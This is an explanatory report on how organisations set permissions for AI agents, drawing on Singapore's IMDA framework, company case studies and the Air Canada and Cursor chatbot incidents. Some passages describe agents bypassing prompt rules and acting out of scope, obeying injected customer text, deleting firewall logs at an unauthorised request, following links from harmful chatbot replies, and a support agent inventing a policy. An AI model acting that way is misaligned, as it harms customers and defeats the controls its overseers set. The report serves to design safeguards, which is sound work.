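# What organisations let AI agents do: policies on customer messages, money, personal data and decisions about people

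## What it means to permit an AI agent to act

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using software tools. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also look up records, send messages and move money. An organisation that deploys an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. The organisation's written rules on this are its permission policy.

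Many companies already let such systems act unsupervised. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large firms, 59% said their conversational AI and virtual agents could either follow set rules with nobody routinely checking or complete a whole process without human sign-off (reported by Pogorelec, 2026, in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The managers were describing their own teams, so the figure measures what they believe is in use.

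### One agent, six actions

An online shop might use an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, asks for a refund and mentions that they have moved house. With the right tools, the agent could read the order, draft a reply, send it, refund the price, change the delivery address or close the account.

Reading the order changes nothing in the shop's records, but it exposes the customer's data to the agent. A draft has no effect until somebody sends it. Once the reply is sent, the customer has the shop's promise in writing, and a refund moves money. Patel's *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an editorial for customer-service managers, sorts permissions in a similar way. A read-only agent checks the order status. A recommend-only agent suggests a refund and leaves a clerk to decide on it and make it.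 A draft-only agent writes the whole reply, but a person must send it. Patel then separates low-risk actions that the agent completes by itself, such as opening a support ticket, from those it completes only after approval or verification, such as refunds and address changes. In his last mode, the agent stops and hands the case to a person.

Approving an action is also a permission. The *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)*, a fill-in policy template for agents on Microsoft's Copilot products, lists it as a separate category alongside reading, writing and executing. The shop could let a second agent approve the first one's refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, accepts approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and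 adds human approval for high-stakes ones. It also says that the people who design or operate the system must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise, the shop's agent would decide whether a person needs to check its own refunds.

Closing the account differs from the other five actions because it takes something away from a person. A decision that denies somebody a job, a loan or treatment is an adverse decision. Data protection law has a narrower term, the solely automated decision, for a decision that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement and that has legal or similarly serious effects. Being refused a mortgage would be serious enough to count, but losing an account at a kettle shop rarely would be.

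### Action-space and autonomy

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two aspects of how much an agent may do. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to proceed, without a set procedure or a person's approval.

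Suppose the shop's agent starts with two tools, one for looking up orders and one for writing drafts, and works only when a clerk hands it a message. The shop can widen only the action-space by adding the refund and address tools and making the agent stop for the clerk before each use. The agent can then issue refunds, but it decides no more than it did before. Or the shop can increase only the agent's autonomy by keeping the same two tools and letting it work through the inbox overnight, unsupervised, choosing which orders to open and how to answer. It could write 300 drafts by morning without moving any money.

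*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its whole account on this separation, treating autonomy as something developers choose, whatever the agent is capable of. In the web version's examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools could keep stopping to ask its user for feedback.

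The action-space is easy to list when the shop builds six separate tools. It is much harder to list for what IMDA calls a computer use agent, which clicks and types on a screen as a person would. If the shop gives such an agent a browser and a clerk's login, the action-space is everything that login allows, including functions nobody thought to list.

### Four levels of human involvement

Autonomy depends partly on the agent's instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves it less to decide, and partly on how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, which look like this in the shop:

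- **The agent proposes and a human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action. The agent suggests a refund and drafts an apology, and the clerk checks both before anything happens.
- **The agent and the human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. Here the agent finds the order unprompted but stops before the refund, and the clerk may rewrite the reply halfway through.
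- **The agent operates and a human approves.** Approval is necessary only at critical steps or after failures. The £35 kettle refund goes straight through, and a £400 refund for a coffee machine waits for the clerk.
- **The agent operates and a human observes.** The agent finishes the job without asking. The clerk may read through a sample of cases on Friday.

An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves, edits or rejects the action. The shop removes more checkpoints further down the list, until none remain.

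IMDA refers readers to Feng and colleagues for these levels, but its scheme differs slightly from theirs. Theirs has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA has no consultant level, in which the user comments on the agent's plans and can ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work. At the lowest level of the original scheme, the user does the planning and the agent helps on request, whereas IMDA's agent proposes actions for the person to check.

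One agent can also operate at several levels at once. The shop may just observe order lookups but require its approval for every change of address. Policies therefore work better when they set a level for each action rather than for the agent as a whole.

### Instructions and enforced controls

Suppose the shop wants no refund above £50 without a clerk's approval. It can put an instruction in the agent's prompt, the standing text that sets out the model's role and rules: "Never refund more than £50 without approval." The model reads this instruction together with the customer's email, in which the customer may claim that a manager has already agreed to refund a £180 coat. If the model then calls the refund tool with the figure 180, the payment goes through, because nothing checks the model's output before the money is sent.

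The shop can instead build the cap into the payment tool, which then rejects any request above 50 that a clerk has not approved. The customer's story may persuade the model, but it does not affect the tool's check. This is an enforced control, meaning that the software blocks the action whatever the agent decides.

IMDA prefers enforced controls, especially for riskier actions, and warns that prompt-level safeguards "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". The Australian Signals Directorate also notes that agents may bypass instructions to reach their objectives, and Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, gives survey evidence that acting out of scope is common. Yet companies do not seem to put enforced lists of permitted actions first. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers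 for their two main AI controls. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, and defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter. Because respondents could pick only two, the other three quarters may well have such a list but rate it lower. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio blames friction, saying that firms mean to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better but rarely do.

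An enforced control can still fail because it checks only what someone thought to include. A cap of £50 per refund would not stop an agent from issuing four £45 refunds on the same coat, so the shop also needs a cap per order. The payment tool also cannot verify a customer's claim that a kettle was broken. IMDA acknowledges that where fixed rules cannot capture a risk, as with harmful content, a safeguard that itself relies on a model may work best.

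It also matters when a system checks an agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose system grants broad access at start-up and never rechecks it. An attacker who compromises an added scheduling component can use the agent's account-management functions, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The system should have checked permissions at every request.

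### What a permission policy contains

The core of a permission policy is a list of actions with a status for each: alone, with approval, or forbidden. Risk decides which status an action gets. Next to the status stand the limits, which are fixed bounds such as an amount, a number per day or a list of allowed recipients. The whole list should follow least privilege, meaning that the agent gets only the access its task needs. For the shop it might look like this, with invented figures:

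| Action | Status | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Alone | Orders of the customer who is writing | Database returns no other records |
| Draft a reply | Alone | One open draft per message | Agent can write only to the drafts folder |
| Send a reply | With approval | Address on the order | Only a clerk's account can send |
| Refund up to £50 | Alone | One per order; £500 a day in total | Payment tool rejects the excess |
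| Refund above £50 | With approval | Price paid | Payment tool waits for a clerk |
| Change an address | With approval | Before dispatch only | Order system waits for a clerk |
| Close an account | Forbidden | None | Agent has no tool for it |
| Change its own permissions or the log | Forbidden | None | Agent has no rights to either |

This shop trusts its agent with a £50 refund but not with an email because the payment tool can check an amount. No comparably simple test shows whether an email promises something the shop cannot deliver. A more cautious shop would follow Patel and require approval or verification for every refund.

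Approval policies will not cover every action an agent might attempt. IMDA advises denying an action by default when no policy covers it, and also when the person who should approve it is unreachable.

The policy also names an owner. The *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)* has separate lines for a business owner, a technical owner and an approver from compliance or risk. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Firms have reason to write this down, because 37% of respondents in Pogorelec's survey said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

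A log records what the agent read, proposed and did. The shop needs it to find out why a customer got two refunds, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the log. Zorz's figures suggest that many logs are incomplete. While 84% of respondents claimed to see how their AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

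Finally, the policy needs a way to revoke access. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and keeping these identities in one central system. If an agent uses a clerk's login instead, the log records its actions under the clerk's name, and the shop cannot lock the agent out without also locking out the clerk.

The *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)* adds a test before launch, in which staff try the forbidden actions and check that the software blocks and logs each attempt. The shop's staff, for example, would request a £51 refund.

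### Why rules for staff do not carry over unchanged

The shop probably has rules for its clerks, perhaps including the same £50 discretion over refunds, and it can keep them. Least privilege and separation of duties are old ideas, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but it cautions that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

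Part of the problem is that staff rules rely on judgement nobody wrote down. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. A technician might have asked why, but the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Speed and volume make a larger difference. A clerk who misreads the returns policy and accepts kettles sent back too late handles perhaps 50 messages a day, and a colleague may well notice by the afternoon. An agent with the same misreading could answer 2,000 messages overnight. If one in ten concerned a late return and the average refund were £40, the shop would lose £8,000 without any refund exceeding the £50 cap. The £500 daily total in the table, which a shop might never think to impose on a clerk, would stop the loss after the twelfth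 refund. An early error can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure and later orders rely on it.

The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an agent can act differently when given identical prompts, so one successful test proves little. But a fault in something every conversation shares, such as an outdated policy document, can affect all of them at once.

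Having a clerk approve all 2,000 replies doesn't solve the problem either. IMDA warns that continuous approval causes alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. It suggests tracking how long reviewers take and the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that they change or reject. A low override rate may mean that the clerk is approving replies without properly checking them or that the agent is nearly always right, and the shop can tell which only by having someone else check a sample of the approved replies.

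## Setting permissions by risk: Singapore's framework and the firms that use it

The owner of the invented shop could probably sort its eight actions by instinct, but a bank or a software company with hundreds of tasks needs a method. Singapore's government offered one on 22 January 2026, when Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in Davos. The framework is voluntary. According to her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it is for organisations that build their own agents as well as those that buy them. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added case studies of the rules firms set for their own agents.

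### What raises the risk

IMDA breaks risk into impact, meaning how much harm an error would do, and likelihood, meaning how probable the error is. It lists factors for each and illustrates them with contrasting agents:

| Factor | Raises | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
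| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses internal tools only | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database | Writes to it, or can operate any screen |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the firm |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
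| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The firm built it and can inspect it | A vendor runs it and discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works in sequence | Several agents decide together |

An agent with access to external systems may leak data or overwhelm another company's system with requests. It may also read text written to mislead it, an attack called prompt injection. Google and several Singapore agencies saw this in a trial of a computer use agent that tested other companies' chatbots for safety. When a chatbot's replies contained harmful instructions, the agent sometimes visited the web addresses they gave.

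Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its agents different amounts of information for this reason. The 26 agents it uses internally get as much as possible. Howard, which answers outsiders' questions, gets a special dataset that the other agents select, and employees vet each message before Howard receives it. The company expects to drop the vetting once Howard is more reliable.

It is easy to misjudge whether an action can be reversed. A shop can delete a purchase order from its own database, but that undoes very little if the supplier has already shipped 500 kettles. IMDA therefore asks whether a change triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

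The table describes accidents better than attacks, so IMDA also recommends threat modelling, in which a firm works out the specific steps an attacker could take. One technique, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through the system. At the shop, one agent might summarise a customer's complaint email and pass the summary to another agent that can issue refunds. The customer's words can then reach the refund agent even though it never reads the email.

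IMDA notes that fixed software serves some tasks better, so the assessment should sometimes conclude that an agent isn't needed. For example, a shop that refunds every parcel missing for 30 days only needs a rule that checks how long the parcel has been missing.

### Limits on tools, autonomy and area of impact

Once a firm has chosen a use, it sets limits, and those on tools follow the principle of least privilege. A coding assistant that already has the current software documentation, for example, may not need to search the web. IMDA also suggests dividing agents by function, so that the IT helpdesk agent cannot access the staff records that a human-resources agent uses.

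To limit an agent's autonomy, the firm writes a procedure and makes the agent follow it, preferably by building the workflow to enforce the order of the steps.

The area of impact is how far damage can spread when the other limits fail. A firm can run the agent in a closed environment with little access to networks or data, and it needs a way to take the agent offline. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, also limited the potential damage by introducing agents gradually. When it rolled out two coding agents in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on systems that were not critical and held less data. It barred the agents from servers that would have connected them to more tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved servers, which it needed before extending the agents to other agencies and then to contractors.

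### Identity and delegated authority

Limits on an agent work only if the systems it uses can identify it. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament in November that confidence in agents depends on knowing which agent is acting, what it may do and who answers for it, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

A separate identity for each agent is not enough on its own, because the same agent may act for different people. An assistant may fetch a report for a trainee and later for a director, who may be entitled to see more. IMDA therefore wants the record to show whether the agent acted independently or for a named user. Its rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. Without that rule, a clerk barred from the salary file could ask an agent to open it.

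An agent should have no more permissions than the person who authorises it, and most agents should have far fewer. A finance director may be able to approve a payment of £1 million, but an agent that books the director's train tickets does not need that power. IMDA advises limiting each authorisation to a period or a session and preventing the agent from transferring it to another. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation every month.

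A firm can test whether an agent gives users only the data they are allowed to see. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers staff questions about the business. Knovel Engineering, an outside consultancy, tested it with seven user accounts across several business domains. For instance, the testers logged in as someone with access only to property data and, over several messages, led up to asking for a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see if it would fill in the rest.

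Existing identity systems are usually built for one person with fixed permissions, so they work badly when an agent serves several people at once or starts other agents to do parts of its work. If a manager and a trainee share a chat with an agent, the cautious choice is to let it reveal only what both are allowed to see, though that makes it less useful to the manager.

Recognising agents from other organisations is harder still. AsiaOne describes IMDA's work with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies on whether the internet's domain name system, which translates web addresses into machine addresses, could also identify agents. GovTech is building a registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, is developing a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction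 goes through. The government may eventually build a national registry. Even a perfect registry would not improve an agent's decisions, so a properly identified agent could still pay the wrong invoice.

### Approval checkpoints and residual risk

IMDA suggests approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making a payment. X0PA, a recruitment software company, places them at shortlisting and final selection. A checkpoint can also depend on circumstances. Choosing a delivery route is normally harmless, but an agent that picks one twice as long as the median should stop and ask for approval. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

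A reviewer can accept or reject an agent's request to open a database, but for a long plan, editing it before the agent starts may be more productive. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to state the risk. For high-risk actions, the firm can require the reviewer to write down a reason.

Firms also have to decide how long an approval lasts. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A permanent approval can cover more than the person intended. In Tencent's example, a developer approves a command that fetches documentation, and a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then require fresh approval if it detects the difference.

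IMDA's default is to refuse an action when no approver can be reached. This does the shop little harm, since a refund can wait until morning. Refusal is less safe when delay causes damage, such as when an agent needs approval to disconnect a server that an attacker is using. For such cases, a firm would do better to approve a narrow emergency action in advance and name a deputy who can be reached at night.

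IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain after all these measures, and leaves the organisation to judge whether this residual risk is tolerable.

### Dayos: three tiers of IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software, applied this kind of assessment to its own IT support. It replaced its ticketing system with an agent that receives every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. The changeover took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

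Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong? Can the action be undone? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores placed each type in a tier:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
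| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of ledger accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of new software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the lowest tier, the agent proposes solutions, and the user confirms or objects to each one, until the ticket closes. For each action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly. In the middle tier, the agent reads logs and queries the connected systems to find the probable cause, then writes a summary for a qualified engineer. Dayos may later let the agent take some of the forbidden actions if safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection prove effective.

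The scheme is sensible because it uses engineers' time where a mistake would be hard to repair. Its weak point is the lowest tier, where the user who confirms the agent's proposal is also the person who wants the access. The confirmation shows that the user is satisfied, but not that they are entitled to the access. An agent can reverse a password reset, but if it gave the new password to an impostor, the impostor may already have read the mailbox.

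The tier a request falls into also depends on how the agent reads the ticket. "Please give me access" might mean access to a shared folder or administrator rights, which are at opposite ends of the table. An enforced control would help, because if the agent's own account cannot grant administrator rights, the agent cannot grant them by misreading a ticket.

The biweekly audit is more likely to reveal repeated faults than single ones. Suppose the reviewer reads 5% of the records and recognises every error in them. The reviewer then has a 5% chance of finding a single wrong decision. If the agent makes the same mistake on 20 tickets, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 64%. If biweekly means every two weeks, a mistake made just after one audit goes unseen for a fortnight.

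### OCBC: an agent that drafts and does not decide

Dayos varies the agent's powers by type of ticket. OCBC, a large Singapore bank, uses an agentic system for one kind of work and restricts the system at every stage. OCBC's private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to establish how clients acquired their money, a standard check against money laundering. Staff used to read the client's documents and write a source-of-wealth memo. The system now extracts the relevant facts from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and drafts the memo according to the bank's guidelines.

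OCBC limits its AI agents in three ways. Each agent performs a narrow task, such as extracting, drafting or checking. Agents can start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They cannot make decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept the client. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo.

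Under IMDA's risk factors, the data are sensitive and the domain tolerates few errors, but the action-space is tiny. The agent can only write drafts, and the bank can throw away a bad memo. This is much safer than letting the agent accept clients, though a draft still has influence. If the agent leaves out a company with unexplained income, the memo may still read well, and a reviewer who sees only the memo has no reason to look for the company. The earlier review of the documents is therefore more valuable than the review of the memo, as long as the reviewer opens the originals.

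### When a review pays for itself

IMDA mentions approval for payments "above a predefined amount" but does not suggest an amount. A simple calculation can give a firm a starting point, though it is an illustration and does not come from the framework.

Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, L the loss from each wrong action, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the firm loses p × L per action on average. With review, it loses p × (1 − d) × L to the errors that slip through and also pays c. Review is therefore cheaper when

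p × d × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 70% of errors and a review costs $1.50, about three minutes of work at $30 an hour. A review breaks even when an error would lose 1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $107. Reviewing a $35 refund would save 49 cents on average, less than the $1.50 it costs, while reviewing a $400 refund would save $5.60.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5%, the break-even loss rises to about $429. If a tired reviewer catches only 35% of errors, it rises from $107 to $214. A firm that applied the formula mechanically would therefore review fewer actions when its reviewers became less careful, when it should probably improve the reviewing instead. The formula also leaves out the delay to customers and the good actions that reviewers wrongly reject.

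The formula fails badly for rare, large losses, mainly because nobody knows the error rate, p. If an agent handles 1,000 test cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A review of an action that could lose $1 million might then be worth anything from nothing to $2,100. Knowing p would not fully solve the problem. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million makes a review worth 70 cents, so under the formula a $1.50 review is not worth buying. A firm with $5 million in reserves may reasonably pay for it anyway, because the firm could not survive the loss.

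The formula undervalues reviews when the same error repeats across many cases. It counts only the loss a review prevents in that one case, but finding one instance of a shared fault lets the firm stop the others. Suppose an outdated policy document makes the agent wrong in 10% of 2,000 cases, and each error loses the firm $60. Every case is below the $107 threshold, so nobody reviews any of them and the firm loses $12,000. Reviewing 50 random cases would have cost $75, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one. This assumes the reviewer isn't relying on the same outdated document, since a reviewer who was could miss the error every time.

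The formula does not account for people's legal rights. L measures only the firm's loss, but when a lender wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, most of the harm falls on the applicant. Data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions, whatever a review would cost. A firm should therefore use the calculation only for frequent, reversible actions whose losses it bears itself, such as small refunds, and still review a random sample of the cases below the threshold.

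### Objections to the framework

No one has to follow the framework, but other rules still apply to a firm that ignores it. Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI and instead regulates by sector and use, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. A minister told parliament in October 2026 that existing guidelines and regulations cover agents, as Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The minister was answering questions raised after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database. The government was also considering tougher measures, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

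Finance has gone furthest. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which Benicia Tan (2026) describes in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They take effect in October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to comply fully. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company supplies or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines are weaker than a statute, but a bank has strong reasons to meet its supervisor's expectations. They cover AI in general, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. So the reply to the objection is fairly good for OCBC but weaker for Dayos,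 a software company with no comparable supervisor.

A more serious problem is that the case studies are mostly the firms' own accounts. IMDA invites companies to submit examples of responsible deployment, so a firm whose agent failed has little reason to apply. Dayos reports what it saved on licences but not how often its agent resolved a ticket wrongly, and OCBC does not report how many drafts its reviewers corrected. Industry praise needs similar caution. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) quotes April Chin of Resaro as saying that the framework fills a critical gap, but Resaro sells AI assurance and gave feedback on the framework.

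The case studies show that a working company can run such a scheme, and they give enough detail for others to copy or criticise it, but they are poor evidence that the scheme prevents harm. Outside testing, such as Knovel's work for City Developments, may provide better evidence. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents and announced an accreditation programme for outside testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). An accredited tester could use such checks to measure the error rates that the case studies leave out.

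Finally, the framework sets no numerical thresholds, so two firms could follow it and reach very different policies. Some of that variation is justified, because a single national figure would be wrong for most firms. In the calculation above, changing only the error rate moved the break-even loss from $107 to $429. But without a set figure, a firm can call almost any residual risk tolerable, and outsiders have no threshold to hold it to. Firms could solve much of this problem themselves by recording each threshold with the error rate and reviewer accuracy they assumed, naming the person who accepted the remaining risk, and recalculating when audits show that the assumptions were wrong.

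## Messages to customers: the Air Canada case and review before sending

The invented shop lets its agent pay small refunds on its own but has a clerk send every reply. Although a reply moves no money, a company can end up owing money because of what its software tells a customer, as Air Canada found in 2024.

### What the chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

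Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket out that day and a full-price ticket home on 16 November, then applied for the refund the next day. Air Canada refused it. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

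Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer, and a single member decided it on written evidence. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it and that they lost money as a result.

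Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not used those words. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

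The airline also pointed out that the linked page had the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but this defence failed because the airline never supplied the relevant text.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, C$812.02 in all. (His arithmetic contains two slips of C$10, both against Moffatt. On his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

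### What the ruling settles

The ruling makes clear that a company that deploys a chatbot to customers is responsible for what the chatbot tells them. It gives much less guidance on what a company must do to take reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot, so he did not address how much testing would have been enough. He also did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer in the contract would have protected the airline.

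A wrong answer does not always lead to a payment. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have taken a last-minute flight at full fare, but a customer who would have bought the same ticket anyway would have had a much weaker claim.

No other court has to follow the decision. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes. Sookman (2024), in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. If he is right, another court could reach the same result without making much new law, so companies would be unwise to dismiss the case just because the sum was small.

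### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, told a customer about a restriction that did not exist. Some users found that switching computers logged them out. One of them emailed support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device for security reasons. The reply spread on Reddit, where some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and confirmed that customers could use several machines. The company also began to label AI-written replies to support emails.

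Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could have more than the company's policy allowed, and Cursor's agent told a customer he could have less. A cap on refunds would have caught neither error, because neither system was issuing a payment. Cursor's label is accurate and may make readers more careful, but the customer who wrote to Sam was asking about the company's own rule and had no better place to check the answer. Rivers's reasoning also suggests that a company cannot escape liability by leaving the checking to its customers.

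### Who sends the reply

Patel distinguishes the content risk of a wrong answer about returns from the operational risk of a wrong refund. In the Air Canada case the two risks overlapped, because the wrong answer led to the refund. He also suggests a more useful starting point for a policy: "What customer commitments could this agent create, change or reverse?" The shop's agent commits the shop to very little by giving a customer the dispatch date of an order, but it commits the shop to a refund by saying that used kettles can be returned.

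The strictest choice is draft-only permission, under which a clerk checks every reply before it is sent. A clerk who opened the linked page would have caught the Air Canada error before Moffatt saw it. But at one minute per reply, a clerk would need more than 33 hours to check the 2,000 replies an agent could write overnight, and a customer who wrote at midnight would wait at least until morning.

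The shop could instead let the agent send replies without review on listed subjects, such as opening hours and the progress of an order. But one message can cover several subjects. A customer who writes "Where is my parcel, and can I send it back if it arrives after Friday?" is also asking about returns, which are not on the list. Whether an instruction to stay on the list works depends on how the model interprets that message. To enforce the limit, the shop could have the software insert the delivery date from the order record into a fixed sentence, so the agent could not add a promise about returns.

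A third possibility is to let the agent send everything and have a clerk read a sample later. This is too late to stop the first customers from receiving a mistake, but a quick correction can still reduce the harm. Moffatt bought the ticket home five days after the chatbot's reply. If Air Canada had found the error and written to Moffatt by 15 November, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying back, and the airline would probably have avoided just over half of the damages. A shop that samples replies therefore needs to be able to find everyone who received the same wrong answer and send them a correction, because fixing the agent alone would leave those customers relying on that answer.

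The shop can always pass certain subjects to a person, however it handles the rest. Patel would stop the agent for payment problems, high-value orders and policy conflicts, and also suggests stricter approval for frustrated customers. A question about a bereavement fare would be a good one to pass on, because it involves money, an exception to the normal price and a person in distress. The software has to recognise such messages, though, and a customer may ask about a refund without using the word. The shop could catch some of these by also checking the agent's replies and holding any that mention money.

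Most organisations will need a mixture. The shop might let its agent send delivery dates without review, hold its drafts about returns for a clerk to check, and pass every threat of legal action to staff.

### Two companies that review messages

Convictional's *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025), a software company's rules for its own staff, lets employees use agents to draft emails and documents, but an agent may not communicate with customers unless a person reviews each action. An employee therefore cannot approve fifty emails by approving the plan to send them. The company tells staff not to approve actions they do not understand, and holds them responsible for everything an agent does on their behalf.

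A rule like this is only an instruction, though one addressed to people. Convictional strengthens it by telling employees not to give an agent write access to personal email, private Slack messages or any other channel where the agent could send messages as the employee. If they comply, the agent cannot send anything. The policy is looser about new tools. The chief executive must approve them, but an employee who has waited more than 24 hours for an answer may start experimenting. IMDA recommends the opposite default for agents' actions.

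Convictional's approach suits a company where each employee supervises a few agents and knows the customer concerned. It would be hard to apply to an inbox with thousands of messages a day, and the policy does not cover that case.

Staff at Stability Solutions vet outsiders' messages before the company's agent, Howard, receives them. According to IMDA's case study, they filter out prompt injections and questions designed to extract trade secrets or personal data. The company also gives Howard explicit rules against revealing sensitive information, but the case study does not mention any review of Howard's replies.

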